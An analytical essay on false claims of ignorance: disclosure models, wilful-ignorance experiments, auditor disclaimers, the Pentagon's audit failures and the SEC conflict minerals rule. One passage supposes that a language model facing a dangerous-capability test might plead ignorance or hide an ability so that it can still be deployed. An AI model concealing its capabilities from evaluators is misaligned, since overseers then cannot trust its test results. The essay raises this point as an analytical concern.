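Judging how hard a question is takes expertise that the agency head may not have. Backus and Little suggest peer review, in which other experts judge whether a study could answer its question without trying to answer it. An overseer can also ask a second expert whether the evidence is solid, and can pay that expert a flat fee and choose someone who is unlikely to be hired again and so has less reason to impress. The working paper adds that companies with many new and difficult questions may do best when experts manage other experts. These arrangements depend on the second expert's competence, and even a competent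 reviewer can misjudge whether a question was answerable.

Developers who train models have an easier job because they can make a question unanswerable themselves, as OpenAI did with its impossible tasks. KARL's eight attempts at each question are a rougher check of how hard the question is.

### Companies with bad news

The scientist has no stake in whether the chemical is harmful, but a company that makes it does, and might want to hide what it knows.

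A simple argument suggests that hiding information would fail. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for a course at Stanford, uses the example of students who can choose whether to show an employer their grades, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 show their grades, the rest average 2.9, and the employer will assume that figure for anyone who stays silent. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by showing theirs, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45 and leads more of them to speak up. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain by showing their grades.

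Unraveling requires the employer to know that every student has grades to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered managers who withhold information even though releasing it wouldn't harm the business. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and investors can't tell the two groups apart. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea. In this model, saying "I don't know" has the same effect as staying silent, because anyone can say it.

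To see which companies hide their value, suppose each has a true value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A share p of companies don't know their value. The rest can either prove it or claim ignorance, and they claim ignorance if their value is below some cut-off T.

The companies claiming ignorance are then a mixture. A share p of all companies are honestly uninformed and worth 0.5 on average. Another share, (1 − p)T, know their value and are hiding it, and these are worth T/2 on average. Investors value an ignorance claim at the average of the whole group:

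[p × 0.5 + (1 − p)T × T/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)T].

A company at the cut-off is indifferent between proving its value and claiming ignorance, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out and rearranging gives T² = p(1 − T)², so T = √p/(1 + √p).

If half of the companies are informed, p is 0.5 and the cut-off is about 0.41. If 90% are informed, p is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.24. The share of all companies that claim ignorance is √p, and the rest of this table follows from that.

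| Informed companies | Cut-off | All companies claiming ignorance | Share of those claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| **90%** | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| **99%** | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As real ignorance becomes rarer, fewer informed companies can hide what they know, but claims of ignorance also become less believable. When 99% of companies are informed, nine out of ten such claims are false.

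The honest companies are worth 0.5 on average, but because of this, investors value them at 0.41 when half of all companies are informed and at 0.24 when 90% are. Smith notes that the pattern of withholding the companies settle on gives silence the lowest value that any pattern could.

Smith suggests that the model suits drug trials, whose results can transform a company's value and arrive at times outsiders can't predict. He doubts it explains silence about earnings, since it's hard to see how a company could lack useful information about them. Managers also volunteer bad news more often than the model predicts, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candor. The model seems to fit the company with tin of unknown origin fairly well, because outsiders can't easily tell how far the company has traced its supply.

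### When a false claim pays

Dye's companies face no risk of being caught. If an overseer sometimes checks, a false ignorance claim pays only when

gain > check rate × chance of detection × penalty.

The gain is how much more the party gets for claiming ignorance than it would get for telling the truth. The check rate is the share of claims that the overseer examines, and the chance of detection is the probability that an examination exposes a false claim. The penalty is everything the party loses when caught, including the gain.

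Consider a case where half of the companies are informed. The overseer examines one claim in ten and exposes half of the false ones it examines, so a liar has a 5% chance of being caught. With a penalty of 2, twice what the best company is worth, the expected penalty for lying is 0.1. This lowers the cut-off from 0.41 to about 0.32. The checks deter companies with mildly bad news, which had little to gain from lying, but those with the worst news still hide it.

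The expected penalty for lying would have to reach 0.5 to deter even a company worth nothing, because investors would value a company claiming ignorance at 0.5 if every such claim were honest. If a liar has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be 10. Few companies could pay ten times what the most valuable one is worth, so the overseer would have to check more often or get better at detecting lies. If the penalty can't exceed 1, a liar needs to have at least a 50% chance of being caught.

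*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) reaches a similar result for investors who sometimes learn whether a company had received information. The cut-off falls steadily as their chance of learning this rises.

Later events can also expose a false claim of ignorance. Jung and Kwon describe managers who release information after investors get bad news about the company from another source, showing that things aren't as bad as feared. If a company is worth 0.35, its managers might stay silent while investors value a silent company at 0.41, but speak up if outside news lowers that value to 0.25. The timing suggests that the managers knew all along, although an overseer would have to rule out the possibility that they had only just found out.

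Heavy penalties are risky when the overseer can make mistakes. If an examination wrongly judges 2% of honest claims of ignorance to be false, and the penalty is 10, an honest party loses an average of 0.2 per examination. That gives it a reason to invent an answer, at least when nobody can easily check it. The companies in Dye's model can't invent answers, because investors can verify anything they disclose.

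### People who choose not to know

A check for false claims can't catch a party that has avoided finding out, because its claim of ignorance is true. Neither model covers this case. In one, an expert's knowledge depends on ability and the state of the research, and in Dye's, chance determines whether managers receive information. In practice, a company that suspects bad news can decide not to look.

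In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether people do this. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and their choice also gave another person either $1 or $5. In one version, taking the $6 left the other person with $1, so a fair-minded participant would give up a dollar. In another, the $6 option was also better for the other person. Participants didn't know which version they were in, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. 44% chose without looking, according to Grossman and Hua's (2025) review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. Dana and colleagues also found that people were significantly less generous when they could leave the outcome uncertain.

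The result has held up well on average. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to look good to the researchers. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies that used the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, analyzed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in this and similar experiments and found that 40% avoided easily available information, and that the option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

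The share of participants who stayed ignorant varied widely across the 14 studies, from 16% to 73%, and Grossman and Hua mention several settings, including some donation experiments, where researchers found no effect. Some participants probably just weren't paying attention, rather than looking for an excuse to be selfish, so the 40% figure is better read as the share who didn't look, whatever their reason. The stakes were also only a few dollars, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a company would pass up information worth millions.

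Ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose whether to look, and fell further when the game showed them the information unless they opted out. People seem to find ignorance a weaker excuse when they have had to ask for it. An overseer could therefore require a company to record that it decided not to trace its tin, instead of accepting a blank on a form. This may not be enough, since some people stay ignorant even when they have to choose to, and others do so even when ignorance costs them money.

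Onlookers' reactions are part of the problem. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance could still protect people from blame. Participants who expect lenient treatment have a good reason to stay ignorant. But criminal courts in some countries treat deliberately avoiding the truth much like knowing it, a doctrine known as wilful blindness.

### Whether audiences are skeptical enough

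Dye's model assumes that investors correctly estimate how many silent companies are hiding something, but in experiments many people fail to do so.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player private information that they could reveal to or withhold from a second player, who had to guess it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers weren't skeptical enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. The informed players predicted the guessers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected more trusting reactions withheld more.

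Overseers who are too trusting do the most damage when real ignorance is rare. Suppose investors believe every claim of ignorance and value each company that makes one at 0.5. Every informed company worth less than 0.5 will then claim ignorance too. If half of all companies are informed, those claiming ignorance are worth about 0.42 on average, so investors overvalue them by 0.08. If 90% are informed, those claiming ignorance are worth about 0.30 on average, and investors overvalue them by 0.20.

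A respondent can also mislead without claiming ignorance. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender tried to get a receiver to make a high guess about a hidden value. The sender held evidence that imperfectly indicated the value and couldn't fake any of it. The sender could show at most one piece in some versions and at most three in others, and either had only that many pieces or chose from 10 or 50.

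Senders with no surplus evidence often concealed unfavorable pieces. Those with more to choose from mostly stopped concealing and showed the most flattering pieces instead. Receivers became more skeptical when senders had more evidence to choose from, but remained too optimistic in every version. They made errors of similar size whether the sender had concealed evidence or selected it, but selection was much more common and so did more harm overall.

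A company with fifty supplier statements could do the same by submitting the three most reassuring. Requiring it to submit three would achieve nothing. Farina and colleagues make this point about mandatory disclosure in general when senders have plenty to choose from. An overseer who has learned to distrust "I don't know" may instead get facts selected to reassure.

A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts. They showed their best evidence when the hidden value was high but withheld it when the value was low, apparently because it would have misled the receiver. Their silence was a fairly reliable sign of a low value, so forcing them to show evidence could leave the receiver worse informed.

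### Matching the model to the overseer

Backus and Little's model applies when an overseer asks for expertise and judges the respondent by the reply, as a client does with a consultant or an editor with a pundit. Dye's model applies when an overseer asks a party about itself or its own products, as investors and regulators do. The same question can fit either model, depending on who is asked. When the agency head asks whether a chemical is harmful, the main danger is a bluff if the respondent is an independent scientist and a false claim of ignorance if it is the manufacturer.

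If the agency head thinks less of anyone who admits ignorance, the manufacturer gains less by claiming ignorance to hide bad news, but the scientist has more reason to make something up. Giving the manufacturer credit for candor, as if it were a modest expert, is the opposite mistake.

A difficulty check helps the agency head judge both the expert and the manufacturer, but it reveals less about the manufacturer. If the research can't answer the question and the manufacturer has no studies of its own, the manufacturer is telling the truth when it says it doesn't know. If an answer was available, the manufacturer may have known it or may never have looked. The agency head needs other evidence, such as internal test results or emails, to tell which.

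Language models can be in either position. A model answering general-knowledge questions on a leaderboard is like the scientist, since it benefits from appearing to know, whichever answer is true. In a test of its own dangerous abilities, where a high score would keep it from being deployed, it is closer to the manufacturer. A developer who has trained a model not to bluff about birthdays has learned little about whether it would admit to a dangerous ability.

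Some respondents have reason both to bluff and to plead ignorance. A scientist who approved the chemical ten years ago and now has to review that decision has a reputation for competence to protect and possibly bad news to hide. Claiming that the old evidence was unclear could serve both purposes. The agency head could pay a different scientist a flat fee to judge whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to answer the question, then compare that judgment with the files on what the first scientist had read.

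## How financial auditors report what they could not establish

Investors rely on auditors much as the agency head could rely on a second scientist. An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells outsiders whether the evidence supports the accounts. But the company usually pays the auditor and may look for a more accommodating one next year, so the auditor is less independent than a scientist who is paid a flat fee and won't be hired again. An auditor can bluff by approving accounts without enough evidence, or evade by claiming ignorance about accounts that are plainly wrong.

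### Four opinions and two questions

An auditor who has completed all the necessary checks and found no serious error gives an unqualified opinion, often called a clean one. Otherwise, under the PCAOB's standard AS 3105, the type of report depends on whether the auditor found something wrong or was unable to check something, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

| | Affects part of the accounts | Undermines the accounts as a whole |
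|---|---|---|
| **The accounts are wrong** | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| **The auditor could not check** | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a furniture maker reports assets of $100 million, including $60 million of inventory and a $5 million stake in a foreign business. If the auditor can't get reliable figures for the foreign business, a qualified opinion is probably enough. It would approve the accounts except for any corrections those figures might have required. If nobody counted the inventory, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. If the auditor counted it, found only $30 million worth and could not persuade the company to correct the accounts, the opinion would be adverse.

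Auditors weigh the size of a problem, how many items in the accounts it affects, and how much those items matter to the business, as stock does to a manufacturer. Two careful auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same gap in the evidence calls for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer.

An auditor may qualify an opinion because of an error in the accounts or a gap in the evidence, and the wording has to show which. In the PCAOB's examples, an auditor who found an error approves the accounts "except for the effects of not capitalizing certain lease obligations". An auditor who lacked evidence refers to the effects of adjustments, "if any", that the evidence might have shown were needed. The PCAOB doesn't let the auditor write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception has to concern what may be wrong with the accounts, not the limits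 on the audit. It also rejects "subject to" as too weak.

### Rules against hiding behind a disclaimer

The PCAOB does not let auditors issue a disclaimer if they believe the accounts are materially wrong. It also requires auditors who issue one because of a real gap in the evidence to disclose any other reservations about the accounts. Suppose the furniture maker never counted its stock, and the auditor also discovers that it left $4 million of debts off its books. The disclaimer must mention the debts too. Without this rule, auditors could use one real gap to avoid reporting other problems they knew about.

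Neither rule does much about an auditor who stopped work before finding anything. The standard allows a disclaimer from an auditor who has not formed an opinion, as well as from one who cannot. The main protection is that the auditor must give all the substantive reasons for the disclaimer. An auditor who never visited the warehouse would have to admit that or lie. If the stated reason is that the company didn't count its stock, a reader can ask the company about it.

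A disclaimer should also not identify the procedures that the auditor did perform. The PCAOB is concerned that they might overshadow the disclaimer, since a reader who sees forty completed checks may conclude that the accounts are mostly fine. The SEC, by contrast, requires the company with untraced tin to describe its search. The difference makes some sense, because the company's effort helps to show whether its ignorance is excusable, while investors reading an audit report mainly need to know whether they can trust the numbers. But omitting the procedures makes it harder for readers to tell a thorough auditor who could not get enough evidence from one who gave up early.

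For the same reason, an auditor who disclaims an opinion can't add that the cash balance is correct. The PCAOB calls such statements piecemeal opinions and also bars them after an adverse opinion. This rule can withhold true and useful information. By contrast, checking a model's long answer claim by claim allows the model to keep the parts it is confident in. An auditor can vouch for the sound parts of a set of accounts only by giving a qualified opinion, which requires the gap to be fairly small.

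A company may hire an auditor to report on its balance sheet alone. The PCAOB doesn't count this as a scope limitation if the auditor has full access to the underlying information and carries out every check they consider necessary. The company and the auditor agree on this narrower report in advance, so the auditor isn't selecting the parts that passed after the rest failed.

When the client itself imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion, even though a qualified opinion might have been enough for a gap of the same size with an innocent cause. A manager who can choose what to hide will probably hide the worst part, so a refusal to unlock a warehouse gives the auditor some reason to suspect its contents, just as investors in Dye's model have reason to suspect a silent company. If a flood destroys the warehouse's records instead,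 the auditor learns little about whether they were accurate.

ISA 705, the international counterpart of AS 3105, uses the same four opinions but goes further when management blocks the auditor. If the possible effects are serious enough to undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor should withdraw from the audit where that is practical and legal, and disclaim only if it isn't. Withdrawing leaves the company without an audit report. Investors may also learn less from a withdrawal than from a disclaimer, because an auditor who disclaims has to explain what went wrong.

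### An unknowable future and a missing file

A company can admit ignorance in its accounts and still receive a clean opinion from its auditor. Suppose a customer sues a furniture maker for $50 million and the court won't rule until next year. Management has to estimate the likely loss or determine that it can't reasonably do so, and then disclose the lawsuit as accounting principles require.

If management writes that nobody can estimate the loss, the auditor tests whether that is true, which is a kind of difficulty check. If the lawyers' letters and the history of similar cases support management, the auditor ordinarily does not penalize the company for not knowing.

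If a company's lawyers have written an assessment of a lawsuit but management withholds it or has discarded it, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion or disclaim one, even though the verdict is no more uncertain than before. The PCAOB doesn't require proof that management meant to hide anything.

In a third case, the auditor sees the assessment and it points to a loss of about $30 million, but management has included no loss in the accounts and described the outcome as impossible to estimate. Management's claim of ignorance has made the accounts wrong, so the auditor can no longer treat this as uncertainty and must give a qualified or adverse opinion.

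In extremely rare cases, ISA 705 requires an auditor to disclaim an opinion because the future is too uncertain. This happens when the auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot judge their combined effect. An example might be a company facing a lawsuit, a disputed license and a loan that is about to fall due, since the outcome of one could decide the others.

### What a disclaimer costs, and whom

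Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), which sets out the views of the US securities regulator's staff, a listed company fails the requirement for a clear audit opinion if its auditor disclaims an opinion "for any reason". The staff then treat the annual report as late, which can stop the company from using the SEC's shorter forms for issuing shares. Companies can ask for a waiver for some qualified reports, but the staff expect to grant one only rarely.

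Adverse opinions fail the same requirement, as do qualified opinions, whether they report an error or a gap in the evidence. Equal treatment removes one reason for a company to obstruct its auditor. Suppose a company faced a penalty of 10 units for rejected accounts, but the SEC reduced it to 4 when the auditor could not reach an opinion. A company with badly wrong accounts could then reduce its penalty by 6 units by losing its files before the auditor read them. If the penalty is 10 in both cases, losing the files gains the company nothing, at least with the SEC.

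The drawback is that a company whose records burned in an accidental fire faces the same rejection as one that shredded them. That seems harsh on the company, whose ignorance may be unavoidable, but an investor deciding whether to buy its shares needs reliable figures in either case. An honest disclaimer can also seriously harm the client that pays the auditor's fees, so the client has a strong reason to press for a clean opinion or look for another auditor. Auditors have a reason to resist this pressure, because they fear being blamed later for approving false accounts.

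The same SEC staff are even stricter about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts. Management must conclude that the controls are either effective or ineffective. It can't report that it could not tell, except in a few cases, such as a business bought during the year. If it could not assess some controls, it must decide whether that gap is serious enough to call the controls ineffective.

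Auditors may disclaim an opinion on a company's controls, although the SEC's staff expect this to be rare. They must still describe any serious weakness they found. Disclaimers were more common when the requirement was new. In 2005, the trade publication Compliance Week described several companies whose managers had not reported on their controls or had not finished assessing them. Nasdaq threatened to delist one of them, the supercomputer maker Cray, but then decided that it had complied with the rules.

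Lawyers told Compliance Week that companies did better in the market when they explained the problem early and fully. But an analyst who followed Cray thought investors had made little allowance for the difficulty of the new rules. These are impressions rather than measurements, and they concern controls. A company whose auditor disclaims an opinion on the accounts themselves is in much worse trouble.

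Researchers have tried to measure how share prices respond to opinions other than clean ones. Wu, in an overview of this work, explains that prices should fall because such an opinion can mean that the company has breached its contracts, which may transfer wealth from shareholders to other parties. The measured effects are less consistent. Shevlin and Whittred (1984), in *Audit Qualifications and Share Prices*, found no substantive evidence of an effect in the month when a qualified report came out. But companies with certain types of qualification had done worse than expected over the previous twelve months. Investors may already have known of the trouble from other sources and so learned little from the auditor's report.

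Two Italian studies, compared in Brunelli (2023), did find that share prices fell after auditors raised doubts about whether a company could stay in business. In the study covering 2007 to 2010, prices fell only when the auditor had also qualified the opinion, whereas the study covering 2009 to 2015 found that prices fell on average across all such reports. These doubts are bad news about the business itself, so the results are weak evidence of what investors think when an auditor merely couldn't check something. US disclaimers are also hard to study because the SEC doesn't accept them, which gives companies a strong reason to resolve the problem before they file.

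### The Pentagon's audits

A government department can't be delisted from a stock exchange for receiving a disclaimer. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) received one on its accounts every year from its first full audit, for fiscal 2018, through fiscal 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) attributes the eighth disclaimer to financial information that was not reliable enough. Khan, a director at GAO, told Congress in *DOD Financial Management* (2026) that the department was the only one of 24 major agencies that had never received a clean opinion.

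The department's problem is mostly avoidable ignorance on a very large scale. In the testimony *DoW Financial Management*, deputy inspector general Mansfield (2026) listed three obstacles: the department has to account for more than $4.7 trillion in assets, it relies on hundreds of aging systems that don't meet requirements, and its accountants make adjustments that they can't support with documents. Those adjustments came to more than $859 billion in the last two quarters of fiscal 2025. Mansfield also stressed that management is responsible for the figures. Auditors can report that information is missing and recommend changes, but they can't supply the information themselves.

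The auditors' report for that year, in the Department of War's *Financial Section* (2025), lists 11 parts of the department whose own auditors had disclaimed an opinion. Together they held at least 43% of the department's assets and 64% of its budgetary resources. The inspector general's office followed government auditing standards, not AS 3105, but it also disclosed the errors it knew about. The department had recorded money for partner countries' forces as spent when it moved the money into a trust fund, rather than when it bought anything, and this misstated the accounts by $18.9 billion. It had also left off its books a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter.

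The auditors treated these matters as limits on the scope of their work. That description fits the spare parts, because the department had no reliable data on their number or value. It fits the $18.9 billion error less well, because the auditors knew what the error was and how large it was. But the report discloses both problems, which matters more than how the auditors classified them.

Khan's figures let readers compare the first audit with the eighth. A material weakness is a flaw in controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error going uncorrected.

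| | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts of the department with their own accounts** | 24 | 28 |
| **Disclaimers among them** | 16 | 11 |
| **Clean opinions among them** | 6 | 11 |
| **Department-wide material weaknesses** | 20 | 26 |
| **Findings that auditors issued or reissued** | 2,595 | 2,473 |

More parts of the department can now support their figures, but the number of underlying faults has hardly fallen. During the 2025 audit, auditors closed about a third of the findings open a year earlier. In 2024, the inspector general's office identified 17 weaknesses serious enough to prevent auditors from reaching a conclusion, and by the end of fiscal 2025 the department had resolved one.

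The audits have been useful even though they ended without an opinion. From 2019 to 2023, they helped the department find more than $16 billion in assets and inventory that it had not been tracking. Better records also helped its logistics agency fill about 59,000 overdue orders worth $287 million. If Congress had ended the audits after a few disclaimers, the department might not have found much of this property.

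A congressional subcommittee's scorecard reflects that view. On audit results, a military service gets an A or B for a clean opinion, depending on whether weaknesses remain. It gets a C for a qualified opinion, a D for a disclaimer and an F only if no audit took place. For fiscal 2025, the Army, Navy and Air Force each got a D. This partial credit is sensible, because a service that undergoes an audit and fails has done more than one that doesn't allow an audit. But credit for taking part gives a service no reason to improve after the first year, so the scorecard grades progress separately. All four services, including the Marine Corps, got Fs for both closing findings and reducing weaknesses.

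The Marine Corps received its first clean opinion for fiscal 2023, after a two-year audit. Auditors made more than 70 site visits, tested about 26 million assets, and did extensive physical counts of equipment and ammunition. They had to check so much because they could not rely on the Corps' own controls. The Corps has kept a clean opinion since, although seven material weaknesses remain. It holds slightly more than 1% of the department's assets, so the same method would take far more work for the rest of the department.

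### Whether repetition has weakened the signal

The Pentagon's ninth straight audit failure came on November 16, 2026, according to *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, said that 14 of its 25 reporting entities had passed, up from 11, and that "a majority of assets from the department are on clean opinions" for the first time.

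That was premature, because the department's figure of more than 56% of assets includes opinions it expected to receive in January and February 2027, according to its announcement as summarized in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026). One new clean opinion, on a health care fund for retirees, had arrived that month. The department was still waiting for the auditors' conclusions on several other entities that it hoped would do better.

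Even if every expected opinion arrives, the headline figure draws attention to the parts that passed and away from the failure of the whole, which is what the PCAOB's ban on piecemeal opinions is meant to prevent. The entities' clean opinions are legitimate because they have separate accounts and audits. But rules for auditors don't stop the audited organization from advertising its best results.

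Nine failures in a row have probably made the overall verdict less informative, since anyone who expected the ninth learned almost nothing from it. The department has not faced an obvious financial penalty either. For fiscal 2027, the president requested about $1.5 trillion for it, 44% more than the year before. Governments set military budgets mainly for other reasons, so the request doesn't prove that nobody cares about the audits. Congress has also required a clean opinion by the end of 2028, and the department expects to spend $1.7 billion on supporting its audit in fiscal 2027.

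The details behind each disclaimer are still informative, because the list of weaknesses changes even when the verdict doesn't. Khan worries most that the 2028 deadline has shifted attention from the weaknesses to the verdict. The department now plans to support its largest balances with documents and direct testing, partly using AI tools, and would leave key faults in its controls unfixed for at least two years. Mansfield accepts that direct testing can show whether a balance is right, but doesn't accept that it can replace controls. A correct count of spare parts in September doesn't stop someone from losing or stealing them in October. Khan also warned that pressure to get a clean opinion could tempt people to cut corners.

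The department also plans to reduce its 25 separate audit opinions to eight. The Department of War's March 2026 memo, *Coordinated Changes to DoW Financial Statement Presentation and DoW OIG*, requires the department's comptroller to approve any stand-alone audit not on the memo's list. Fewer audits could let staff concentrate on the largest problems, as Mansfield expects. They would also give Congress less information if the overall opinion is another disclaimer, because some accounts that used to pass or fail separately would no longer exist. The Army's working capital fund, which received its own disclaimer for fiscal 2025, will stop publishing separate accounts in fiscal 2027.

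## When companies may report that they do not know

Congress has given the Pentagon until the end of 2028 to get a clean audit opinion. Regulators of private companies must similarly decide how hard a company has to look before it can answer "unknown", and how long it can keep giving that answer. Many rules therefore impose a duty of inquiry, which means they accept "unknown" only if the company has looked with reasonable care. The US conflict minerals rule, under which about a thousand companies a year report on their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, is a well-documented example.

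### From the solder to the mine

Congress ordered the rule in 2010 because armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) were financing themselves from these minerals. The SEC adopted it in 2012, and the first reports were due in 2014. A company goes through up to three steps:

1. It determines whether its products need any of the four minerals, either to work or to be made.
2. If they do, it carries out a country-of-origin inquiry to find out whether the minerals came from the DRC or a neighboring country, or from scrap.
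3. If it has reason to believe that they may have come from mines in the region, it carries out due diligence. This means tracing the minerals back through its suppliers and trying to establish whether they benefited armed groups. It then files a conflict minerals report, unless it has found that the minerals came from elsewhere or from scrap.

Suppose the electronics maker learns that its tin came from a smelter that buys ore from many countries, including the DRC, and can't find out which ore went into its solder. The SEC gives this kind of smelter as an example of a reason to believe that the tin may have come from the DRC, so the company has to move on to due diligence.

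The SEC considered two other triggers for the third step. One would have required only companies that knew their minerals came from the region to continue. The electronics maker could then have stopped at the smelter, and companies would have had an incentive not to learn the source. The other would have required every company that couldn't rule out the region to continue. Each would then have had to prove a negative, perhaps at great expense over a tiny amount of gold. The SEC chose "reason to believe" as a compromise and added that companies may not be "willfully blind" to warning signs.

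The first inquiry, made in the second step, has to be reasonably designed and carried out in good faith, because a company that barely looks may never find a reason to believe anything.

### A temporary "undeterminable"

For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, the SEC let companies describe products as "DRC conflict undeterminable" if their due diligence couldn't establish whether the minerals had financed armed groups. They still had to report what they had done to trace the minerals and any steps to improve the search, but they didn't need an independent audit of the report. A company couldn't use the label for a product if it knew that some of the minerals in it had financed armed groups.

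When the period ended, a company that still didn't know whether its minerals had financed armed groups would have to describe its products as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" and pay for an audit. A company that knew its minerals had financed armed groups would have to use the same words. A company with bad news would therefore have gained nothing by claiming not to know, as with the SEC's equal treatment of disclaimers and adverse opinions.

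The auditor would check only whether the company had designed its due diligence according to a recognized framework and had done what it described. This could expose a company that reported a search it hadn't made, but it wouldn't establish where the tin came from.

The deadline never had its intended effect. In April 2014, a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to describe their products as not found to be conflict free violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The SEC's staff then told companies that they didn't have to use any of the labels, and that they needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". Companies could therefore report an unknown source without paying for an audit. None of the 100 companies in GAO's sample of 2023 filings used the conflict-free label.

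The staff went further in April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, saying they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence part of the filing (Morrison, 2017, *Corp Fin Posts Update on Conflict Minerals Disclosure Compliance/Enforcement*). The SEC's acting chair found it "difficult to conceive of a circumstance" that would favor enforcing the requirements for a report or an audit, according to *Conflict Minerals Report No Longer Required* (National Law Review, 2017).

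The staff's statement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the whole rule. But the relief was still in place in May 2026, according to *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden. Companies must still make the first inquiry in good faith and file a short form describing it.

### What companies reported

GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) estimates, from a random sample of filings, that 79% of the companies filing in 2015 carried out due diligence. Of those, 67% could not confirm the source of their minerals. GAO put that share at 53% for 2022, from a sample of 100 filings, and at 62% for 2023, from a sample of 100 of 1,017 filings. Each of these two later estimates could be off by up to 10 percentage points, so the rise may be due to chance.

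All three percentages leave out companies that didn't do due diligence. In 2023, 94% of filers did it, so about 58% of all filers searched further and still had no answer. GAO also reports that after the first inquiry alone, 33% of companies couldn't tell whether their 2023 minerals came from the region. That figure isn't comparable with the 67% from 2015, which was measured after due diligence.

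More companies did not know where their minerals came from after the longer search than after the first inquiry, probably because the first inquiry requires less certainty. A company that finds a mixed smelter among its suppliers can report that its tin may have come from the region, then fail to confirm it in the longer search.

Companies found it even harder to tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. In 2015, about 97% of those that did due diligence couldn't tell. In 2023, 15% could, and all of them reported that no armed groups had benefited. Yet a Belgian research institute that visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between 2021 and 2023 found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55% of small gold mines and 35% of small mines for the other three minerals.

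Dye's model of disclosure predicts a pattern like this, in which companies with good news report it and those with bad news claim ignorance. But the same pattern would appear if companies stopped buying from suspect sources once they found them, and some told the SEC they might do this. The filings are therefore a reason to check some of the ignorance claims, but they don't show that any particular one is false.

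### Hard to trace, or no reason to look

One explanation for these results is that the minerals are very hard to trace. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and some electronic parts pass back and forth between factories several times. In the 2023 filings, 66% of companies mentioned complex supply chains or a lack of information about specific products, and 43% mentioned incomplete or inaccurate replies from suppliers. Smelters often treat the origin of their ore as a trade secret, so some auditing programs publish only a combined list of source countries for all their smelters.

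The other explanation is that companies had little reason to look harder once "we could not determine" was an acceptable answer. Some people in the industry told GAO that companies had taken the 2017 statement to mean that the SEC wouldn't enforce the rule. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 included an independent audit, and 114 cited the SEC's guidance as the reason they didn't. The number of filers also fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, although mergers and companies leaving the stock market may explain part of the drop.

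The filings are evidence against the extreme version of either explanation. In 2023, six years after the staff stopped insisting on due diligence, 94% of companies still reported doing it, so they had not simply stopped looking. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, an article by another law firm, reports that most companies kept including the longer report. Tracing isn't hopeless either, since one company reported that it had removed every smelter that did not meet an auditing program's standards.

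A weaker version of the second explanation is harder to reject. About 95% of the 2023 filers surveyed their suppliers, and nearly all of those companies used the same standard template. A company can send the template every year, collect the same vague replies and truthfully describe this as a search. Customers may expect the company to send the survey, but neither they nor the SEC gives it much reason to pursue a supplier that never answers.

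The data can't show how much the lenient treatment matters, because no group of companies has ever faced the stricter version. Companies made the 2015 filings while they could still use "undeterminable", and the later ones after the relief. The rule as adopted would have been a useful test, because larger companies would have lost the "undeterminable" label two years before smaller ones. If larger companies had then started finding their sources sooner, that would have been good evidence that the label had discouraged them from looking.

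### Better tracing, but no less violence

Companies seem to have become better at the first inquiry. The share that could give at least a preliminary answer about where their minerals came from rose from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023. It varied from year to year, and fell from 66% in 2021 to 51% in 2022, but GAO considers the overall rise statistically significant. The rise came mostly from companies reporting that their minerals may have come from the region, which is some evidence against widespread evasion because that is the less welcome answer.

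The rule also encouraged the industry to build tracing schemes, in which workers bag minerals from an approved mine and attach an identifying tag. One organization that runs such a scheme recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and classed 159 of them as highly serious. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme had tagged minerals as coming from approved mines when they came from unapproved ones, including some that armed groups occupied. A company that relied on false tags could search carefully and still reach a confident but wrong answer.

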